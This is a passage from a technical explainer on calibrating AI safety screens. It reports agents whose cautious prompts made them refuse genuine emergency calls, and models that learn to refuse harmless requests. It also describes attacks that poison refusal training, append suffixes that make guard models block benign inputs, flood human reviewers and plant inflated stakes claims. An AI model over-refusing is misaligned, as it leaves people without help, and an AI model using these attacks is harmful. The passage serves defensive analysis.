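If 1% of inputs are harmful, Aegis has the lowest ECE but the highest cost, higher even than using no guard. At 5%, WildGuard's cost becomes the lowest, and Aegis's becomes lower than Llama Guard 3's. These costs are for the guards' default decisions, and an operator could probably lower them by choosing a threshold that suits the error costs and the base rate. The false-alarm rates may also be lower in ordinary traffic, because some of Hu's harmless items were written to look harmful.

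## False alarms, review of uncertain cases and exaggerated stakes

An attacker who can't get harmful inputs past a screening system may still be able to make it block harmless ones. A low threshold makes this easier. An ordinary message with a true risk of 0.01 has log-odds of −4.60. Its log-odds must rise by 4.60 to reach a threshold of 0.5, but by only 1.65 to reach a threshold of 0.05. A single phrase that is six times as common in harmful inputs as in harmless ones is enough to reach the lower threshold.

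Each false alarm adds only 1 to the total loss, but an attacker may cause thousands of them. An operator who receives enough complaints may also raise the threshold or switch the filter off, which lets real attacks through.

### Making harmless inputs look harmful

One method is to contaminate the training data. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues showed that an attacker could do this to a spam filter that learns from the mail it receives. The attacker sends messages full of ordinary words, people correctly label them as spam, and the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam.

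Suppose a filter trains on 10,000 legitimate messages and 10,000 spam messages, and the word "invoice" appears in 100 of the legitimate messages and 20 of the spam messages. Its likelihood ratio is 0.2, so it lowers the log-odds of spam by 1.6. If an attacker adds 200 spam messages containing the word, it appears in 220 of 10,200 spam messages. The ratio rises to about 2.2, and the word now raises the log-odds by 0.8. The attacker can also raise the ratios of thousands of other words by including them in the same 200 messages.

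Language models that refuse harmful requests have a similar weakness. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes an attack that adds refusals on chosen harmless topics to the safety training data, so that the model learns to refuse those topics. Models can also learn to refuse harmless requests without an attack. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that the harmful requests used in safety training also contain harmless wording, and models learn to refuse other requests that share it.

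An attacker who can't touch the training data may still be able to add text to other people's requests, for example by tampering with a prompt template. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) started with an openly harmful prompt and repeatedly replaced and deleted parts of it, checking that a guard model still flagged it. This produced strings of about 30 characters that did not look harmful. Llama Guard 3 blocked over 97% of harmless requests that had such a string at the end. Without access to the guard's internals, the attack still worked on 85% of requests. With GPT-4o, it worked on at most 16%. All these models are now old. The two defences they tested weakened the attack, but the guards then detected fewer than 30% of harmful prompts.

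Attackers can also imitate ordinary traffic. In the screening game, with a threshold of 0.05, 50 harmful inputs that look exactly like 950 harmless ones are enough to make blocking them all as good as allowing them all. One attack can therefore get 19 harmless inputs blocked, which does as much harm as letting the attack through. At a threshold of 0.001, one attack can get 999 blocked. Recalibration doesn't help, because blocking is the right decision until the system has evidence that separates the two kinds of input.

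### When refusing is the costlier mistake

In some systems, refusing a legitimate request is worse than obeying a manipulated one. If the loss is 19 for a false alarm and 1 for a miss, the threshold is 0.95, so the system should carry out a request unless it is at least 95% sure the request is harmful.

Yusuf, Aditi and Mazed (2026), in *SentryBench*, tested this situation with AI agents that can send public alerts, dispatch responders and look up citizens' records. They built 190 scenarios from real emergency-call transcripts, disaster messages and known attack texts. Some scenarios were genuine emergencies, some were ambiguous reports, and the rest contained an attack. For scenario $i$, let $u_i$ be 1 if the agent fails to respond adequately and $o_i$ be 1 if it takes a forbidden action, such as sending a false alert. The average harm over $N$ scenarios is

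$$H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(c_i^{\text{under}}\,u_i + c_i^{\text{over}}\,o_i\right),$$

where the two costs can differ between scenarios. If a more cautious agent refuses some emergencies that it would otherwise have handled, it lowers the average harm only if the attacks it prevents would have cost more than those refusals.

The researchers compared three versions of each agent: one with no defence, one with a prompt telling it to escalate to a person rather than act when in doubt, and one with a "trust gate". The gate marks untrusted text as data and searches it for known attack patterns. If it finds one, it sends any consequential action to a person.

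| Model | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Emergencies refused | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | none | 2.7% | 37.5% | 0.85 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | cautious prompt | 1.8% | 65.0% | 1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | trust gate | 0% | 35.0% | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 3.7% | 44.4% | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | cautious prompt | 0% | 100% | 1.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | trust gate | 3.7% | 44.4% | 1.00 |
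| GPT-5 | none | 0% | 62.5% | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | cautious prompt | 0% | 100% | 1.60 |
| GPT-5 | trust gate | 0% | 37.5% | 0.60 |

The cautious prompt caused the most harm with every model. On Haiku it prevented one successful attack but added eleven refusals among 40 emergencies. Every successful attack in the study suppressed a real emergency, so attacks and refusals both left someone without help, and the ranking probably doesn't depend much on exactly how the two are weighted. The wording of a report also mattered. Haiku refused 18% of emergencies described in call transcripts but 83% of those described in terse disaster messages.

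The evidence for the trust gate is weaker. Judging by the percentages, Sonnet and GPT-5 each faced only eight or nine emergencies, so GPT-5's improvement from 62.5% to 37.5% is a difference of two cases. The gate also can't stop an attack that matches none of its patterns, which is how the one successful attack on Sonnet got through. The scoring may also exaggerate the harm from caution, because it counts escalation to a person as adequate only in some scenarios. A human dispatcher might still have been able to handle some of the "refused" emergencies.

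### Chow's rule for three actions

Review can reduce both kinds of error if the reviewer is good enough and has time. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, gives the optimal rule for deciding when a classifier should decline to answer. In the screening system, suppose a reviewer always decides correctly and each review costs $r = 0.5$. For an input with true risk $p$, the expected costs are

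$$\text{allow: } 19p, \qquad \text{block: } 1-p, \qquad \text{review: } 0.5.$$

Allowing an input has a lower expected loss than review when $p$ is below $0.5/19$, or about 0.026. Blocking has a lower expected loss than review when $p$ is above $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. Between these two values, the system should send the input for review. For example, when $p = 0.20$, the expected loss is 0.80 for blocking and 0.50 for review.

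For other costs, the two thresholds are $r/c_{FN}$ and $1 - r/c_{FP}$. They meet at the two-action threshold $t^*$ when $r = c_{FP}\,c_{FN}/K$, which is 0.95 here. If $r$ is higher than this value, the system should never send a case to review.

When both errors cost 1, the thresholds are $r$ and $1-r$. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system then needs only to determine which of the three ranges the probability is in, not its exact value. However, *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and reviews when the probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

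Reviewers also make mistakes. If a reviewer misses a fraction $m$ of harmful inputs and wrongly blocks a fraction $f$ of harmless ones, a review costs $r + 19pm + (1-p)f$ on average. With both error rates at 10%, review is worthwhile only for risks between 0.035 and 0.14, compared with 0.026 to 0.5 for a perfect reviewer. Above 0.14, the review and the reviewer's misses together cost more than the false alarms that the review prevents.

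### Confident misses and exhausted reviewers

Review doesn't help with attacks that the model scores near zero, because the system allows them immediately. Most of the missed attacks in Biswas's tests had scores near zero.

An attacker who can lower scores has to lower them only slightly further to avoid review. The limit for allowing an input falls from 0.05 to 0.026, a difference of 0.67 in log-odds. An attacker with a budget of 2.5 can no longer get an input with a true risk of 0.30 allowed automatically, since its score falls only to 0.034. An input with a true risk of 0.10 is still allowed without review.

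Attackers can also flood the reviewers with uncertain cases, even harmless ones. Suppose reviewers can handle 100 cases a day and ordinary traffic produces 60, each with a risk of 0.20. If an attacker adds 400 more and the reviewers choose at random, they will see only about 13 of the ordinary 60. The cost of the other 47 depends on what the system does when no reviewer is available. Blocking them costs 0.30 more per case than review would have, or about 14 in total, while allowing them costs 3.30 more per case, or about 155. The system should therefore return to the two-action threshold of 0.05 when the reviewers are busy, instead of allowing every unreviewed case. Automated reviewers can also run out of time or computing budget, and *From Shield to Target* (2026) found that such an attack either gets harmful content through or blocks legitimate work, depending on the default.

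*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives the best rule for deciding whether to accept a language model's answer or send the question to an expert who has a queue. The cost of sending a question includes the expert's fee and the expected increase in later costs from a longer queue. The system should therefore send fewer questions as the queue grows, and it can't send any when the queue is full. If a longer queue raised the cost of a review in the screening system from 0.5 to 0.8, the range of probabilities for review would shrink to between 0.042 and 0.20.

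The system studied by Saketos and colleagues learns whether an answer was correct only after an expert has reviewed it. If it overestimates accuracy at some confidence level, it stops sending those answers for review and never gets the data to correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a pessimistic estimate of accuracy until enough reviews have come back. They tested this in simulations using medical exam questions, for which the model's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. Treating that confidence as a calibrated probability led to 20 to 65 times as much regret as their best learning method. But they assume that cases arrive at random from a fixed population, so their guarantees don't cover a deliberate flood of cases.

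### A test with 47,611 inputs

*From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tests how well review works for prompt injection. The researchers ran TypeSafe's model Jev, both sizes of Prompt Guard 2 and the general language model GPT-5.5 on 47,611 inputs from four collections. Of these, 41,981 were attacks, mostly instructions hidden in documents from BIPIA. The harmless inputs included prompts written to resemble attacks.

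For Prompt Guard and GPT-5.5, the researchers also rescaled the probabilities by temperature scaling, fitted on separate data.

| Detector | AUC | Attacks missed at 0.5 | Harmless flagged at 0.5 | ECE | Brier score | Average score of missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.871 | 64.9% | 4.8% | 0.541 | 0.440 | 0.163 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.757 | 93.2% | 10.0% | 0.821 | 0.817 | 0.011 |
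| The same, rescaled | 0.757 | 93.2% | 10.0% | 0.571 | 0.439 | 0.287 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.714 | 90.8% | 14.3% | 0.801 | 0.794 | 0.017 |
| The same, rescaled | 0.714 | 90.8% | 14.3% | 0.607 | 0.495 | 0.234 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.897 | 17.1% | 13.0% | 0.221 | 0.163 | 0.059 |
| The same, rescaled | 0.897 | 17.1% | 13.0% | 0.269 | 0.165 | 0.131 |

Jev ranked attacks better than Prompt Guard, but its probabilities were not consistently better than the rescaled probabilities of the larger Prompt Guard model. Jev's ECE was slightly lower and its Brier score almost the same, but its log score was worse, at 1.432 compared with 1.104. The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers did not rescale Jev's probabilities. The high calibration errors partly reflect the mix of inputs. Since 88% were attacks, scores that were correct for an equal mix of attacks and benign inputs would have been too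 low by 2.0 in log-odds.

The attacks that the larger Prompt Guard missed had an average score of 0.011, below the 0.026 threshold under which the three-way rule allows an input without review. Rescaling raised their average to 0.287, which is within the range for review. But rescaling keeps the inputs in the same order, so it also moves harmless inputs with similar scores into that range.

Lan and colleagues then used Jev or one of the Prompt Guards as a first screen and GPT-5.5 as the reviewer. They sent the most uncertain inputs for review first and increased the share until the whole system missed no more than 1% of attacks. These are the results at that point:

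| First screen | Inputs sent for review | Attacks missed | Harmless inputs blocked | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 91.89% | 0.998% | 40.6% | 1.387 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 92.45% | 0.998% | 43.7% | 1.394 |
| Jev | 92.55% | 0.943% | 45.8% | 1.349 |

The first screen therefore saved very little work. Decisions took an average of 3.7 to 3.9 seconds, compared with 0.04 seconds for the larger Prompt Guard alone. The differences between the three screens are too small to show that one is better.

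The reviewer was part of the problem because the researchers had set its threshold at 0.053, which missed no attacks in the calibration data but wrongly blocked 98.6% of the harmless inputs. If a review costs 0.5, sending a harmless input to a reviewer this strict has an average cost of 1.486, whereas blocking it immediately costs 1. Even on the main test, where the reviewer was less strict, the system blocked more than 40% of harmless inputs.

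The table assumes that a miss costs 100, a false alarm 1 and a review 0.5. Blocking all 47,611 inputs would have cost only 0.118 each, because 12% were harmless. If 1% of traffic were attacks and the screening system's costs applied, blocking everything and using these detectors would both be bad policies. The detectors' false alarms alone would cost at least 0.40 per input if the error rates stayed the same, while allowing everything would cost 0.19. Lan and colleagues also used the test labels to find the 1% point, so an operator who had to choose the share in advance might not achieve even these results.

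### Stakes claimed in the input

The operator sets the costs in these examples. A system could instead estimate them from each input, since some messages matter more than others, but an attacker can then manipulate the costs through what they write in the input.

If the system accepts a message's claim that a miss would cause a loss of one million false-alarm units, the threshold for blocking falls to about one in a million. An attacker who plants this claim in other people's messages can get almost all of them blocked. An attacker who wants to get harmful inputs through can instead exaggerate the cost of a false alarm. If a message claims that a patient will die unless the system answers, and the system raises the cost of a false alarm to one million, the threshold rises to 0.99998.

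Doubting the claim helps only up to a point, because the attacker can claim a larger loss. If the system gives the claim a probability of one in 10,000, the claimed loss adds 100 to the expected cost of a false alarm, and the threshold is 101/120, or about 0.84. If the attacker then claims a loss of one trillion and the probability stays the same, the threshold rises to almost 1.

Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and otherwise threatens to simulate and kill an enormous number of people. The number is far larger than a tower of exponents with 7.6 trillion threes, but it takes only a few symbols to write. Some formal theories of prediction give hypotheses a lower prior probability the longer their shortest description is. Under such a theory, the size of a threat can grow much faster than its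 probability falls. Yudkowsky worried that tiny probabilities of huge harms would determine everything an AI did if it strictly followed such a theory.

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) replaces the threat with a promise. Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day to him. A mugger without a weapon promises to use magic to repay him with 1,000 quadrillion happy days, and Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that this will happen. He hands over the wallet because the expected repayment is 100 happy days and he gives up only one.

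The same difficulty can arise without a mugger. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, considers an agent that gives some probability to every environment a computer program could produce, with a computable lower limit on each probability. The agent's utility depends on what it perceives, and for any limit, some program can produce perceptions whose utility exceeds it. De Blanc constructs a series of environments whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink, so infinitely many of them each add at least 1 to the expected utility, and the sum does not converge. If utility is unbounded in both directions, the expected utility of every policy is undefined, so the agent can't use it to choose between policies.

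### Caps, shrinking probabilities and fixed costs

De Blanc suggests that bounding the utility may be the simplest solution. An earlier paper, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), proves in a similar setting that a computable utility function gives finite expected utilities only if it is bounded. In a screening system, bounding the utility means capping the cost of errors. With a cap of 999, a claimed loss from a miss can't lower the threshold below 0.001.

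A cap prevents infinite stakes, but attackers may still be able to exaggerate the stakes within it. With a cap of 999, an attacker whose claim is believed can raise the cost of a false alarm from 1 to 999, which raises the threshold from 0.05 to 0.98. A separate cap of 5 on the cost of a false alarm would limit the threshold to 0.21, but the system would then ignore most real differences in how much harm a false alarm does.

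Caps also limit the weight given to real large losses, which hardly matters for a mail filter but does matter for a system meant to prevent catastrophes. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. It may be reckless, giving up any certain good for a tiny chance of an enormous gain. It may be timid, allowing someone to pass up an arbitrarily large potential gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Or it may be non-transitive, ranking A above B and B above C, but not A above C. Capping the costs makes a screening system timid. With a cap of 999, it would allow an input that had a one in 2,000 chance of causing a loss of one billion, even though blocking it would cost at most 1.

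Another reply is that larger claims are less likely to be true. If a claimed loss of $x$ were real with probability $1/(x+100)$, the expected loss would be below 1 for every $x$. An attacker could then raise the cost of a false alarm from 1 to at most 2, and the threshold from 0.05 to at most 0.095.

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, test this reply by continuing Bostrom's dialogue. Their Pascal says that the probability of receiving $x$ days of bliss is

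$$\frac{1}{10^6\,(x+1000)},$$

so no single promise is worth his wallet. The mugger then claims that $2^x$ colleagues are silently making the same promise, and the expected value becomes infinite again. Pascal responds by replacing $x$ in the formula with $2^x$. This works, but the mugger objects that he is choosing the formula only to get the answer he wants.

An operator can answer this objection better for modest claims than for enormous ones, because they can check how often modest claims turn out to be true but have no such data for enormous ones. The formula also has to cover everything the attacker might write, including forged evidence and many smaller claims that add up.

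Hiller and Hasan's own solution relies on the possibility of many other muggers. Pascal can ignore a tiny chance of a huge reward if refusing gives him an equally good chance of rewards nobody has mentioned. In screening, the remote possibility that blocking a message will cause a disaster would cancel out the equally remote possibility that allowing it will. But Yudkowsky had already warned that if such possibilities don't cancel exactly, the enormous stakes magnify any small difference that remains.

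The most practical defence for a screening system is for the operator to fix the costs before the input arrives. The input can then affect the probability of harm but not the threshold. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a forum post, similarly suggests that someone who commits in advance to ignoring all blackmail has no reason to pay Yudkowsky's mugger. The post notes that this doesn't solve Bostrom's version, which involves a promise rather than a threat. Fixed costs work against both versions because neither threats nor promises can change them.

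Fixed costs can still differ between inputs. A bank can base them on the payment amount, because a fraudster who changes the amount also changes how much they can steal. An emergency service can set different costs for sending one ambulance and for alerting a whole region. The operator needs to take the facts that determine the costs from the action itself or from records the sender can't alter. If a language model reads the input to choose its cost category, the sender can still lie about the category, but can't push the costs above the largest in the operator's table.

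The remaining disadvantage is that the system ignores true claims about the stakes that it can't verify. A caller who accurately reports an unusually severe emergency gets the same threshold as a caller who invents one. Sending unverified claims to human reviewers can help, but only if attackers can't produce them faster than the reviewers can check them.
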